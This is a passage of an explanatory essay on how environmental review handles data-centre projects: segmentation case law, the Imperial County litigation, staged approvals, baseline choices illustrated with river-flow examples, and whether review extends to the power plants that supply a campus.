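California's rules define a project as "the whole of an action" that may change the physical environment, either directly or through reasonably foreseeable indirect effects. The state's Supreme Court applied this definition to later phases in *Laurel Heights Improvement Association v. Regents of the University of California* (1988). The university had bought a building of about 354,000 square feet in San Francisco for laboratories. A state agency was renting most of it, so the university's environmental impact report covered only the roughly 100,000 square feet it could occupy at first. The university argued that it had not formally decided how to use the rest, but its own statements showed that it meant to fill the building. The court held that a report must cover a future expansion if it is a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the first step and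 would probably change the project's scope or its effects.

A more careful developer would keep such statements out of its files. It might also avoid the test altogether by finding a site where every permit is ministerial, meaning that officials must grant it to any application that meets fixed conditions. California's law exempts ministerial approvals from review, so the developer would have no need to hide the full project.

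Under US federal law, whether two actions must be reviewed together depends on whether they are connected. In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the Forest Service had approved a gravel road into a roadless part of an Idaho national forest after a short assessment, intending to assess the timber sales separately. The appeals court required a single environmental impact statement for the road and the sales, because loggers needed the road to reach the timber and the agency would not have built it without the timber. The agency had itself counted the timber as the road's benefit in its cost-benefit study. The judges also worried that a finished road would bias any later decision towards logging.

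The test of independent utility came from such cases. It allows two parts of a development to have separate reviews if each would be worth building without the other. The test catches splitting by component quite well, because a substation sized for a data centre has little purpose without the data centre. It is much weaker against splitting by phase, because data halls are modular. A 90-megawatt hall can earn money by itself, so it passes the test even if the developer always intended to build more.

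Close timing between projects can help a challenger. In *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. FERC* (2014), a company had upgraded one pipeline through four projects in close succession, and the court held that the federal regulator should have assessed them together because they were physically, functionally and financially interdependent. These precedents probably carry less weight now. The White House council has rescinded its rules, including the one on connected actions, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on whether to study separate projects.

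In *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96, 1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered Irish rules that required assessment of peat extraction only above 50 hectares, with similar limits for new forests and for converting semi-natural land to intensive farming. The court found that a limit based on size alone does not account for a site's sensitivity. It also held that a state exceeds its discretion if it ignores cumulative effects, because every project of a given type could then escape assessment even though together they do serious harm. In *Commission v Spain* (C-227/01, 2004), the Spanish government had treated about 13 kilometres of track as an improvement to an existing railway. The court treated it as part of a 251-kilometre line between Valencia and Tarragona, and refused to let a state avoid the environmental impact assessment directive by dividing a long railway into short sections.

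The directive now requires officials screening a project to consider its combined impact with other "existing and/or approved" projects. Read literally, that wording omits applications still waiting for a decision, so officials might not have to consider four phases together if they were all filed in the same week. The railway ruling should prevent this where one developer is plainly behind all four, but it helps less if four companies file. A developer could also describe the halls as urban development and the engines as an energy project, putting them in different categories with different limits.

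The Clean Air Act takes a more mechanical approach. Under rules dating from 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency treats polluting equipment as one source if it belongs to the same industrial group, stands on contiguous or adjacent land, and is under common control. Suppose two companies on neighbouring plots each install gas engines that could emit 180 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, in an area with clean air where the threshold for a major new source is 250 tons. Each installation would be a minor source on its own, but if the two counted as one source, their combined 360 tons would exceed the threshold, and the owners would have to model the effect on local air and fit the best available controls.

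Developers can use each condition to argue that a development is more than one project. In 2018 the agency advised that "control" means the power to dictate decisions affecting compliance with air rules, so a data-centre company might buy all of a neighbouring plant's electricity without controlling the plant. A federal appeals court held in 2012 that "adjacent" refers to physical distance and not to how closely two operations work together, so a gap between the plots can support treating them as separate. Data processing and electricity generation belong to different industrial groups, although the agency has often grouped a plant with the main business it exists to support. (Whether turbines on trailers are stationary sources at all is a separate dispute.) When equipment is added in steps, the agency combines changes that are substantially related, but it presumes that changes three or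 more years apart are not substantially related.

An official can apply the air rule using a map, a contract and a list of equipment, without guessing at anyone's plans. But the rule combines only air emissions and does not apply to a campus's noise or water.

### Imperial County

Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing wants to build a $10 billion data centre on about 75 acres beside houses in Imperial County, California, in the desert on the Mexican border. The *Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate and Complaint for Injunctive Relief* from the Sierra Club, a national environmental group, lists a 950,000-square-foot building, a 330-megawatt substation, cooling towers, a very large battery and 132 gas generators. The group estimates that the nearest homes are within 200 feet. The county's air already fails state and federal standards for ozone and fine particles. According to *The plan to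 build a massive data center in Imperial County* (2026), an investigation by San Diego's public broadcaster, KPBS, the centre could use almost double the electricity the whole county used in 2024, and 750,000 gallons (2.8 million litres) of water a day.

Sebastian Rucci, the lawyer who runs the company, said he had designed the project to avoid environmental review. He looked only at industrial land where data centres were already a permitted use, because he expected officials there to have no power to refuse. "That is not sneaky," he told KPBS. "That's just smart." He worried about entering a long review without knowing whether he could build at the end.

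Rucci first took the project to the small city of Imperial, which disagreed that it could be approved without environmental review. The city's *Data Center Project Timeline* records that planners found no mention of data centres in the zoning code and listed 16 kinds of environmental effect that might be significant. In July 2025 they estimated that the review and approvals would take six to nine months. Rucci withdrew in August, writing that the company had intended from the beginning to use the ministerial process. By then he had already taken a larger version to the county, for a site a short way down the road. In September the county's planners accepted that county zoning allowed the data centre and its supporting equipment by right.

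The county then handled the parts one at a time. In October the company applied to merge five parcels into one and, separately, to grade the site. On November 3 the county conditionally approved the grading application, but it never issued the grading permit. The city sued in December. Later that month the planning commission voted 5–2 for the merger, one vote short of the six it needed, then postponed the matter until the developer had held workshops with the neighbouring cities and residents. The company appealed to the county's elected supervisors the same day. In January it asked the county to close Leimgruber Road, a public road inside the site.

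On April 7, 2026, the supervisors approved the merger by four votes to one. According to KPBS's *Imperial County supervisors clear path for massive data center complex* (2026), planners described this as the only step at which the county had any discretion over whether the project went ahead. Five days before the vote, the county's outside lawyer had advised that the county had no such discretion. The supervisors' chair called the merger one small element of a larger project. The day after the vote, the county filed a notice, *Lot Merger #00191 and vacation of Leimgruber Road* (2026), in which it claimed two exemptions, one for ministerial projects and one for minor changes to land-use limits. In the same notice, the county described the land as the site of a future data centre complex with its own substation, battery and gas generators.

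The Sierra Club sued Imperial County in May. In KPBS's *Sierra Club sues Imperial County over approval of massive data center complex*, the group's lawyer called the county's approach "classic segmentation", while its local director said the group did not entirely oppose the data centre but wanted its effects studied.

Judge L. Brooks Anderholt issued a tentative decision on August 31 and confirmed it on September 9. Bot Mutiny's *Imperial County Judge Halts Proposed AI Data Center, Orders Full Environmental Review* (2026), which draws on reports by Courthouse News and KPBS, quotes the central passage of the decision, which applies the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA): "Before classifying individual permits, the agency must identify the CEQA project." The county had started with the permits instead. It asked whether officials could refuse each one, decided each time that they could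 not, and concluded that the whole campus was exempt. The judge held that the county must define the development first. If any approval the development needs involves discretion, CEQA covers the whole development.

He also ordered a full environmental impact report. California requires one whenever substantial evidence supports a "fair argument" that a project may significantly harm the environment, even if other evidence suggests otherwise. The claim to a minor exemption failed partly because of cumulative effects, which can rule out such an exemption under California's rules. The company did not contest that finding, according to the Sierra Club and City of Imperial's joint reply to its objections (2026).

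Rucci told KPBS that he would ask for a new trial and, if the judge refused, appeal. He has also said that he is considering other sites with no homes nearby. The ruling does not forbid the data centre. The county also tried to stop it temporarily with a moratorium on data centres. The supervisors declared the moratorium in June, only two months after they approved the merger, for an initial 45 days, and later extended it by more than ten months. *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* (Dodd, 2026) reports that the court found too little evidence of the immediate threat that an emergency moratorium requires, and that the county had to set it aside.

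### Whether a fixed entitlement defeats review

The county and the developer made a serious argument, which should be judged separately from Rucci's candour about his motives. If the law entitles an applicant to a permit, officials cannot withhold it because they dislike what the applicant will build. California's environmental law gives agencies no powers beyond those they already have under other laws. Studying effects that an agency cannot change would waste time.

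The county's lawyer applied this to each approval in a memo included in Imperial County Planning & Development Services' *Appeal #25-0004 & Appeal #25-0005* (2026). The code on mergers sets eight conditions, including that the parcels touch, that each keeps its access to a road and that the merger doesn't conflict with existing structures. None of the conditions concerns electricity, water or noise, and the county must approve a merger that meets all eight.

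Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing argued in its *Real Parties in Interest's Objections to Tentative Decision* (2026) that a report "cannot inform a decision the law has already made". In its view, the county had settled the question in 2017 by adding data centres to the list of permitted industrial uses. The company also objected that the judge had set aside the merger and the road closure without finding that either involved discretion.

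This argument is strong for the merger alone. But the county had accepted in its memo that the "project" means the whole action, and that a project is ministerial only if the agency lacks authority over the environmental effects of the whole. The argument could therefore succeed only if every approval was ministerial, and the judge found that the grading approval was not. Under the county's code, the engineer may refuse a grading permit, attach conditions that serve the purposes of the grading rules, or refer the application to the supervisors. Under California's guidelines, a project with both ministerial and discretionary elements is treated as discretionary.

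The case may therefore depend on grading if it reaches an appeal court. The company says the engineer's powers concern matters like drainage, slopes and the water table, and that he could not use them to make the data centre smaller or quieter. Nearly all the harms the judge listed come from running the campus rather than from moving earth.

The leading precedent, *Protecting Our Water and Environmental etc. v. County of Stanislaus* (2020), partly supports each side. The county had classed almost all its permits for water wells as ministerial. The California Supreme Court held this blanket classification unlawful because the rules required officials to judge whether a well was far enough from sources of contamination. The court added that an agency may have discretion over some harms even if it cannot prevent them all, which supports the Imperial ruling. But it also accepted that many individual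 permits might be ministerial, and the discretion it found bore directly on the harm in question. A power over earthworks is much less directly connected to a data centre's electricity use. If an appeal court accepted the company's view of the grading code, the judge's decision would lose its main support, unless the court found discretion in the merger or the road closure.

Whatever happens on appeal, it is unfair to make a landowner who relies on published zoning fight over the same use again with every permit. This is a good reason for by-right approval where the earlier decision considered development of roughly the size now proposed. Imperial County's 2017 decision apparently did not. According to the company's own filing, the judge observed that public notices had described the 2017 changes as minor, that staff had not separately analysed data centres, and that the initial environmental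 study had only one page on land use. The planning director recalled that staff had compared data centres with other permitted uses, but the county could not find the documents. The ordinance remains valid because the time for challenging it has passed, but it is hard to believe that anyone in 2017 considered a building that would need more electricity than the rest of the county.

Separate permits also let the project's description change without anyone having to reconcile the versions. Rucci had repeatedly promised to cool the centre with recycled city wastewater and take nothing from the Colorado River. The two cities he named said they had made no such agreement. In May 2026 the Imperial Irrigation District, which supplies the valley's water and power, rejected the company's application for river water, and in June the company sued for 260 million gallons a year. That is about 712,000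 gallons a day, nearly all the water the centre was expected to use.

The company says it had also cut the number of generators from 132 to 20 before the April vote, and objects that the judge ordered a report on a design it had abandoned. Its opponents reply that the evidence for the change is an undated presentation and pages from an email, that nothing binds the company to the smaller number, and that the judge's findings did not depend on it. The company may well have meant what it said, but an environmental impact report would have to describe a definite project, and the county could then turn promised reductions into enforceable conditions.

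A report could be useful even if the county cannot refuse the grading or the merger, because other agencies still have real choices to make. The irrigation district must decide whether to supply power, and the local air district must decide on the generators. The air district had already asked for a health risk assessment because its preliminary score put the cancer risk above 10 in a million. A single report on the whole campus would show each agency what the others were assuming.

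The ministerial route has not saved time so far. If the city's review had begun in July 2025 and taken the full nine months, it would have ended in April 2026, the month of the county's vote. This comparison is somewhat favourable to the city, because it had planned a shorter document than a full environmental impact report, and a neighbour might also have sued over that document.

### Reusing an old review for a different project

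An agency can also miss a project's effects by relying on the wrong review. Agencies may reuse an earlier assessment if the new proposal is substantially the same as the old one. This is sensible, since nobody gains from surveying the same plants again for a nearly identical building. But the earlier assessment can miss important effects if a different project is now planned for the same site.

The question of what counts as one project arose with the first data centre approved on US federal land, near Boulder City, Nevada. Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada* reports that the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages much of the federal land in the American West, had approved the data centre based on a review completed for a solar power plant. Environmental groups appealed to a board of administrative judges within the Interior Department. *Judge halts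 data center construction on public land* (Solis, 2026) reported on September 1 that the board had temporarily suspended the approval. A judge wrote that the bureau had acted arbitrarily in finding the two projects "substantially the same".

The board was deciding whether to pause construction while the appeal continued, so it found only that the challengers were likely to win. Its reasoning is still easy to follow. A solar plant and a data centre might clear the same desert and disturb the same animals, and an old survey may be adequate for those effects. But a data centre also uses electricity day and night, needs cooling, and usually has backup engines. A study of the solar plant would not have needed to examine most of this.

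The bureau could have compared the two projects effect by effect, keeping the findings on soil, archaeology and habitat where the footprint and facts had not changed, and commissioning new work on power, water, noise and exhaust. That would have cost more than reusing the whole review and less than starting again. It would also have shown whether the data centre added to other demands on the same grid. The solar study, if it considered the grid at all, would have covered the power supplied to it.

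A developer can split a project and also reuse an earlier review. Suppose a developer obtains a full review for a 90-megawatt first phase, then seeks approval for three more phases under that review on the ground that each is substantially the same as the first. Even if the halls are identical, the fourth brings the total to 360 megawatts. If the local river or grid has a threshold between 90 and 360 megawatts, it will not have shown up in a study of the first phase alone.

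### When approval in stages is legitimate

Developers often do not know what they will build in five years. A tenant may leave, a new generation of chips may need a different cooling system, or the utility may refuse more power. An assessment that specified the exact layout of a fourth phase would be partly guesswork. Requiring a complete design of every phase at the start would also favour the largest companies, which can afford to design buildings they may never construct.

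European law has a workable rule for this. In the *Wells* case (C-201/02, 2004), about reopening an old English quarry, the Court of Justice considered consents granted in stages, where a main decision sets the limits and later ones fill in the details. It held that authorities must assess the effects when they make the main decision, and may leave to a later stage only those effects that they cannot identify sooner. A developer therefore cannot put off studying an effect merely because doing it now would be inconvenient. The Minnesota judges similarly refused to let Faribault leave its analysis to later permits.

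English planners can assess a development before its details are settled by using the Rochdale envelope, named after two court cases about a business park in Rochdale. In 1999 a judge quashed the park's planning permission because the developer had assessed an illustrative scheme that it was not bound to build. The council then granted a new permission that set limits on the development, and in 2000 the court upheld it. Under this approach, the assessor studies the worst effects possible within the permission's limits, and the developer may later build anything that stays inside them.

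For the 360-megawatt campus, the developer would state the most electricity and water that all four phases together could use, and the most engine exhaust and noise they could produce. The authority would assess those maximums once, perhaps approve only the first 90 megawatts, and check each later phase against them. A fifth phase, or a switch from grid power to gas turbines, would need a new assessment. This is much better than assessing each 90-megawatt phase separately, but it tends to overstate effects, since many campuses will never reach their full size. A developer may also have to promise mitigation for buildings that do not exist, or could set the limits so wide that the public learns very little from the study.

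The method depends on knowing whether further phases are planned. Planning applications are a poor guide, because the developer writes them with the review in mind. The amount of power it requests from the utility, the land it buys or takes options on, and the size of the substation it orders are usually clearer evidence. If it applies for a 90-megawatt hall but has asked the grid operator for 360 megawatts, the later phases are foreseeable enough to assess. If it has land and a grid connection for only one hall, and could run that hall profitably for decades, an official can fairly treat the first phase as the whole project.

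Even a first phase proposed in good faith can restrict later choices. Once a company has paid for a large substation, a gas pipeline and a water main, refusing the next hall would leave much of that equipment idle, and the company will use this to argue for approval. The appeals court worried about the same thing with the logging road in Idaho. An authority that approves the first phase without assessing the rest could limit this pressure by allowing only enough power and water capacity for that phase. The developer would then have to pay to enlarge it later, which can be expensive for a pipeline or a substation, so companies that expect to expand have a reason to propose the whole campus at the start.

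## The baseline: what a project's effects are measured against

Once the first phase of a campus is running, its noise and pumping are among the existing conditions an assessor measures for the second phase. The same water withdrawal can look trivial or serious depending on which baseline is chosen.

### Four baselines for one river

Assessors can use the environment's current condition as the baseline, which they can measure directly. They can forecast the future without the project, allowing for changes such as a growing town and a drier climate. They can use a past reference condition, usually from before heavy development. Or they can start from the current condition and add everything that officials have permitted but nobody has built yet.

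Suppose a river once carried 100 units of water in a dry August and now carries 70. Existing permits would let their holders take 15 more. A forecaster expects them to use only 5 of those over the next ten years, and expects drier summers to remove another 3. A data centre applies for 6 units, and local rules treat any loss above 10% as significant.

| Baseline | Baseline flow | Flow with the data centre | Loss the assessor reports |
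|---|---|---|---|
| Today's condition | 70 | 64 | 8.6% |
| Forecast future without the project | 62 | 56 | 9.7% |
| Past reference condition | 100 | 64 | 36%, including 6 points from the data centre |
| Today's condition plus unbuilt permits | 55 | 49 | 10.9% |

Given the same facts, the assessor passes the data centre against today's flow or the forecast, but fails it against the other two baselines.

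Laws only partly settle which baseline to use. The EU directive requires a description of the current state of the environment and an outline of how it would probably change without the project. California agencies normally use actual conditions from around the time the review begins. In 2010 the state's Supreme Court ruled that an air agency could not measure a refinery project against the maximum pollution allowed under the refinery's old permits, because its boilers did not normally run that hard.

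Backup generators raise the same problem. Suppose a data centre's permit allows its diesel engines to run for 500 hours a year, but they run for only 20. The operator then offers to run them for 300 hours a year to help the grid. The neighbours would be exposed to fifteen times as much exhaust as before, but an assessment that used the permitted hours as its baseline would show no increase.

### How a river shrinks by small percentages

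Today's condition is the easiest baseline to defend, since anyone can check it, but it works badly when officials reset it at each approval. Suppose each new project takes 8% of a river's current flow, and officials approve any project that takes less than 10%. Every project passes, but after n projects only 0.92ⁿ of the original flow remains, which is about 66% after five projects and 43% after ten. Measured against the original flow, the total loss exceeds 10% with the second project.

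In this example, each new project takes slightly less water than the one before. If each took a fixed 8 units from a river that began with 100, its share of the remaining flow would rise from 8% to 8.7%, 9.5% and then 10.5%, so the fourth project would fail. By then, the first three would have taken 24% of the river's original flow. If five such projects got their permits before any of them started pumping, each would be assessed as taking 8% of the full flow, so all five would pass and the river would lose 40 units.

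The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a similar drift in a short 1995 essay and called it shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of fisheries scientists, he argued, took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured decline from there. The next generation started from a smaller stock and did the same. They reset the baseline because they had no good way to use older evidence, much of which was anecdotal, and not because a rule told them to.

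### Permits that nobody has used yet

New Zealand has a fairly clear rule on development that is permitted but not yet built. In the Court of Appeal's *Queenstown Lakes District Council v Hawthorn Estate Ltd* (2006), a developer wanted to divide 34 hectares of countryside into 32 house lots. The surrounding triangle of land already had 24 houses, and another 28 had consent. The council wanted to compare the proposal with the landscape as it stood. The judges held that the environment also includes development that the local plan allows as of right, and development under existing consents that their holders seem likely to use. They excluded development under consents that somebody might apply for later, because it was too speculative.

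Counting the 28 expected houses in the baseline helped the developer, because 32 more lots would then change the view less. The council warned of "environmental creep", in which a developer gets consent for a plan with mild effects, leaves it unbuilt, and then presents a more harmful plan as a small step beyond it. The Court of Appeal replied that at some point the new plan replaces the old one, and all of the new plan's effects then count. This is sensible, but officials still have to decide when that point has come.

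The same rule worked against a developer near Christchurch. Taylor and Mackay (2025), in *Cumulative Effects, their Causal Pathways and Social Impact Assessment*, describe a proposed quarry that would have supplied gravel for rebuilding the city after the earthquakes of 2010 and 2011. Several quarries already worked nearby, another was under construction, and others had consent but had not opened. Under the case law, the unopened quarries formed part of the baseline. The judge accepted that dust, noise, lorries and changes to the landscape might each be minor with good management. She refused consent because of their cumulative effect on the area's rural character. (Taylor had given evidence on social impacts in the case.)

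The two cases came out differently because the judges asked different questions about the unbuilt permits. At Queenstown they asked how much the new lots would change a landscape that was filling with houses anyway, and counting the permits made that change look smaller. At Christchurch the judge asked how much quarrying the residents could reasonably live with, and counting the permits made the total look larger. Listing unbuilt permits therefore protects a place only if someone then judges whether the total is acceptable.

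Taylor and Mackay do not name the applicant, but the details match a 28-hectare quarry that Harewood Gravels planned on Conservators Road in Yaldhurst. Bligh, the planner who prepared the application, says both local councils had approved it before the Environment Court refused it in October 2017. According to RNZ's *High Court decision a victory for Yaldhurst residents* (2018), the High Court upheld the refusal, and residents had spent about $100,000 opposing the quarry.

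Existing quarries have kept growing. Bligh lists two 10-hectare extensions to another Yaldhurst quarry, approved in May 2018 and December 2024, and Environment Canterbury's *SOL Quarries Limited* (2021) records consent for an extension on Conservators Road itself. Officials have thus approved at least 20 more hectares of quarrying in an area where a court had found that 28 more would be too many. Dust and traffic may not have risen, though, because an extension may replace a nearly exhausted pit.

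### Whether the past should count

Assessors disagree about whether to measure a project's effects against past conditions. Hamman's guiding questions favour doing so. Duinker and Greig instead define a predicted impact as the difference between two futures, one with the project and one without it, both starting from the present. Since a decision about a new project cannot undo the effects of earlier ones, they consider the past useful only for learning how a river or a fish population responds to stress.

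Duinker and Greig are right about cause. In the example above, the river had lost 30 units before the data centre's owner applied. Refusing the application would save 6 units and bring back none of the 30, so attributing the whole 36% loss to the data centre would be misleading. In *Managing the effects of multiple stressors on wildlife populations in their ecosystems*, Tyack, Thomas and colleagues (2022) also raise a practical difficulty. People have been altering most ecosystems for so long that one developer can hardly account for centuries of fishing, pollution and building.

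The other side is right that how much a loss matters depends on how much is left. If a project takes 6 units from a river, the difference between the futures with and without the project is the same whether the river still has 100 units or has fallen to 40, but the trout may survive only in the first case. An assessor who doesn't know the river's history may also mistake a damaged river for a healthy one. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Duinker and Greig also want to keep the total stress on a valued component within tolerable levels. They even count cleaning up after existing polluters as a way to make room for a new project.

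A fixed limit on total stress removes much of the dispute over the baseline. If the law requires the river to keep 50 units in August, officials need to know only whether the flow will fall below 50, not what it was originally. But somebody has to choose the limit, and the best evidence for it usually comes from the years when the river was healthier. A limit based only on recent decades would treat the river's decline as normal. A limit also gives no reason to act while the river falls from 100 to 51, and people may be unable to agree on one for a view or for rural quiet.

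Once a limit is set, people argue about the forecast instead. With the data centre, the example river would keep 64 units if nothing else changed, 56 under the forecaster's assumptions, and 49 if every permit holder took the full amount. Only the last figure falls below the limit of 50, so the decision depends on how many unused permits officials count. They could count them all and cancel those that stay unused for, say, three years. Cancellation would be hard on a developer waiting for a grid connection, but it would stop old permits from reserving water indefinitely.

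### The Alberta oil sands

A dispute over pollution in Alberta shows what can happen when nobody takes good measurements before an industry grows. Companies have mined the province's oil sands commercially since 1967. Bitumen, the tarry oil they mine, contains polycyclic aromatic compounds, some of which cause cancer. The Athabasca River cuts through natural deposits of bitumen, so some of these compounds would reach the water even without the mines.

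In 2009 and 2010 Erin Kelly and colleagues published two studies of snow and river water, which found that the industry was adding these compounds and toxic metals to the river and its tributaries. This contradicted the established view, supported by an industry-funded monitoring programme, that the contamination was mostly natural. In 2010 a Royal Society of Canada panel concluded that the industry was not then a threat to the river's ecosystem as a whole, but found valid concerns about the monitoring programme. A federal panel reviewed the monitoring the same year. *Characterizing baseline concentrations, proportions, and processes controlling deposition*, a later study of a lake 500 kilometres downstream, cites the federal panel for the point that scientists must know the natural load before they can detect pollution.

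Hall, Wolfe and colleagues (2012) studied the delta 200 kilometres north of the mines in *Has Alberta Oil Sands Development Altered Delivery of Polycyclic Aromatic Compounds*, and still called separating natural from industrial sources of these compounds "a formidable scientific challenge". In 2012, the federal and provincial governments began a joint monitoring programme, partly to assess cumulative effects (Lévesque, Roy and colleagues, 2023, *Dissolved polycyclic aromatic compounds in Canada's Athabasca River*). When the programme began, commercial mining was 45 years old and the industry was producing 1.9 million barrels a day.

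Scientists can recover some of the missing record from lake mud, because each layer traps pollution from the years when it settled. No similar record exists of how loud it was outside a bedroom window before a data centre opened. The lack of early data hurts companies as well as their critics. An oil company with good measurements from the 1960s could have shown how much of the contamination was natural.

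### Google's data centre in Santiago

In February 2020 Chilean officials approved a Google data centre in Cerrillos, part of greater Santiago. It would have cooled its servers with groundwater from three wells. The developer modelled pumping at up to 169 litres a second, or about 5.3 billion litres over a year at that rate. The aquifer was already in such poor condition that the national water authority had stopped granting new rights to it, but the company held older rights, which it had moved from other wells.

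According to the judgment of the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024), an environmental court in Santiago, the water authority said on January 31, 2020 that it could not rule out significant harm from a predicted 60-centimetre fall in the water level. The environmental assessment service asked it to clarify, and a week later the authority answered that, since 2007, nobody had been charged the fee for leaving such rights unused. It therefore presumed that the owners had been pumping all along. On that view, the aquifer would lose the same water with or without the data centre, so the project would have no effect. The authority acknowledged that it had no field measurements to confirm the pumping.

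If one user stops pumping and another takes the same amount from the same aquifer, the total does not change. But officials inferred the amount pumped from a fee record, when they should have had meter readings. Moving the pumping also moves the harm, and the authority itself expected water levels to fall in other people's wells near the new site.

On February 26, 2024, the court held that the assessment had not properly ruled out significant effects on the aquifer. The judges found the water authority's position contradictory and poorly reasoned. They also held that officials must assess such a vulnerable aquifer in its worst foreseeable condition, including the effects of climate change. They acknowledged that no statute or regulation required this. The court annulled part of the permit, sent the water study back so that officials could add climate change "if appropriate", and barred construction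 in the meantime.

The qualification was there because the design had changed. In 2022 Google had told regulators that it would cool the servers with air and not use groundwater. The municipality and all but one of the residents then dropped their challenges. The assessment service decided that the switch needed no separate assessment, but this decision did not amend the permit, so the judges reviewed the project that officials had approved. Reuters' *Google takes Chile data center plans back to square one* (2024) reports that Google said in September 2024 it would rework its plans for the $200 million site from scratch.

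Climate change is relevant in this case because conditions were expected to change even without the project. Central Chile had been in drought for more than a decade, and the data centre had a planned life of 28 years. If rain refills the aquifer more slowly each year, today's water level is the wrong baseline for most of that period. Still, a developer could fairly object to a requirement that was not in the rules when the developer applied. Chile has since made its rules clearer. *Cambio climático y evaluación ambiental* (Fuentes Berríos and Parker Tagle, 2025) traces the regulations and official guides that followed the country's framework law on climate change.

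### What is missing for data centres

To forecast what would happen without a new data centre, an assessor has to estimate how many others will be built, and requests for grid connection are a poor guide. A developer may ask several utilities to power the same campus and build wherever it gets connected first. Suppose a region has five requests for 400 megawatts each, three for one campus and one each for two others. The requests total 2,000 megawatts, but the three campuses would need at most 1,200, and perhaps only one will get funding.

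Overcounting expected demand can make an assessment less cautious, because it makes each new project's share look smaller. A sixth request for 400 megawatts adds 20% to an expected 2,000 megawatts but would double an expected 400. An inflated forecast can also justify unneeded gas plants, which become part of the next baseline once built. New Zealand's rule would avoid this by leaving out undecided applications, but in a building boom those may make up most of the coming development. It would be better to remove duplicate requests before drawing up the scenarios that Duinker and Greig recommend. Texas took a step towards this in 2025 with Senate Bill 6, which requires large electricity users to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state that could lead them to change or withdraw their current one.

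Local officials often sign confidentiality agreements with data-centre developers, which can also hide what existing sites use. In The Dalles, Oregon, the city went to court in 2021 to keep Google's water use from a newspaper. It released the figures the following year, and they showed that Google was taking more than a quarter of the city's water. Until then, an assessment of another large water user would have lacked the largest figure for existing use.

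An accurate baseline is of little use if the assessor does not know what the project includes, and sometimes that has not been settled. *Environmental Lawsuits Present Roadblock for the AI Data Center Boom* (Batt, 2026) describes a challenge to a Minnesota site of more than 100 acres intended for Google. The challengers allege, among other things, that the city of Pine Island was unclear about the scope of the proposal. In May 2026 a county court temporarily stopped construction while the case continues.

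Figures that companies publish voluntarily often cover all their sites together, or a whole year. A company-wide water total cannot show how much came from one stressed river. An annual figure for a single site is better, but it can hide short peaks in use. A data centre that uses 300 million litres a year averages about 0.8 million a day, but if it uses evaporative cooling, it may take several times that in a heatwave, when the river is lowest.

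Equipment also changes faster than permits do. Operators replace servers every few years, while the building may stand for decades. The Santiago design went from water to air cooling within two years of approval, which would have spared the aquifer but probably increased the demand for electricity. Upgrades can reset the baseline if officials compare each increase in a site's load only with the load just before it. After three increases of 20%, the site would use 73% more power than they first approved.

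Equipment that starts running before anyone reviews it creates a similar difficulty. Batt reports that the NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, alleges that the AI company xAI installed 33 gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, without permits or emissions monitoring. The company's filings suggest it will argue that the turbines are exempt as temporary mobile sources. Whoever is right about the law, an assessor who measured the town's air now would count the turbines' exhaust as part of the baseline.

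### A usable record, and who should hold it

A usable baseline record would let an assessor reconstruct any of the four baselines. For a district with several data centres, the record would need to include at least the following.

| Subject | What to record |
|---|---|
| Water | Daily withdrawals and discharges at each site; river flow or well levels in the driest months; the oldest reliable measurements |
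| Electricity | Hourly demand at each site; connection requests, marked as approved, duplicate or withdrawn |
| Air | Hourly pollution near homes before the engines start; each engine's permitted and actual running hours |
| Noise | Sound at the nearest homes, especially at night, before construction begins |
| Permits | Amount permitted, amount used, expiry date and parent company |

Much of the baseline data already exists, but different offices hold it under different names. Measurements of pollution and noise near the site are the most likely to be missing. It is best to take these for a full year because wind, river flow and cooling demand vary with the season. A developer in a hurry could start measuring when it first asks for power, and would often have a year of data before the utility was ready to connect it.

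The public agency responsible for each resource should hold the record, with one shared index of sites and permits. Developers would still supply data, but they should not own the only copy, because each has a reason to keep its figures private and little reason to maintain them after approval. An agency can also keep measuring when a company sells the site or goes bankrupt. Taxpayers need not bear the cost. Duinker and Greig suggest that governments doing regional assessments charge the developers who use the results to recover the cost, and the same charge could pay for gauges and sound meters.

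Companies can fairly keep some things secret, such as which customers rent their servers. An agency can often protect confidential figures by publishing only the total for an aquifer or a substation. This fails where a district has only one data centre, because the total reveals that centre's figure. Officials should publish the water use there anyway. Competitors might learn something about the cooling system, but everyone else who depends on the aquifer needs to know how much water is left.

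Agencies will have to revise the record as instruments improve and operators replace equipment. They should keep the earlier entries and note the reason for each change, so that whoever assesses the tenth data centre can still find out what the river was like before the first was built.

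## How far review reaches: the effects of other projects that a data centre depends on

Good air quality records for a district are useful only if an assessor has to consider the relevant pollution. Much of a data centre's pollution comes from the power plants that supply it, and whether an agency must study a plant can depend on who owns the plant.

A company that wanted to build a 500-megawatt data centre campus on federal land in the American West would need approval from the Bureau of Land Management. It could build its own gas plant on the site, contract with a separate company to build an identical plant on private land across the road, or draw power from the grid, where existing gas plants would generate more. Each option would emit about 1.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, but the bureau's duty to study those emissions would depend on which one the company chose.

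### Foreseeability and jurisdiction

Lawyers have argued for decades over whether an agency should study what its approval will predictably bring about, even if somebody else does it (a foreseeability rule), or only what the agency itself can control (a jurisdiction rule).

| Source of power | Foreseeability rule | Jurisdiction rule |
|---|---|---|
| The campus owner's plant, on the same federal land | Study it | Study it, because the bureau approves the plant too |
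| A separate company's plant, on private land next door | Study it, because nobody would build it without the campus | No duty, unless the two count as a single project |
| The grid | Study it as far as anyone can predict which plants will respond | No duty |

Federal courts have applied both rules. In *Sabal Trail* (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) told FERC, the federal energy regulator, to consider emissions from the power plants that a new gas pipeline would supply, although FERC does not regulate those plants. The jurisdiction rule comes mainly from *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen*, a 2004 Supreme Court case. The president had decided to let Mexican lorries operate in the United States once a safety agency had written rules for their applications. The Court held that the agency did not have to study the lorries' exhaust because it had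 no power to keep them out.

### The Utah railway

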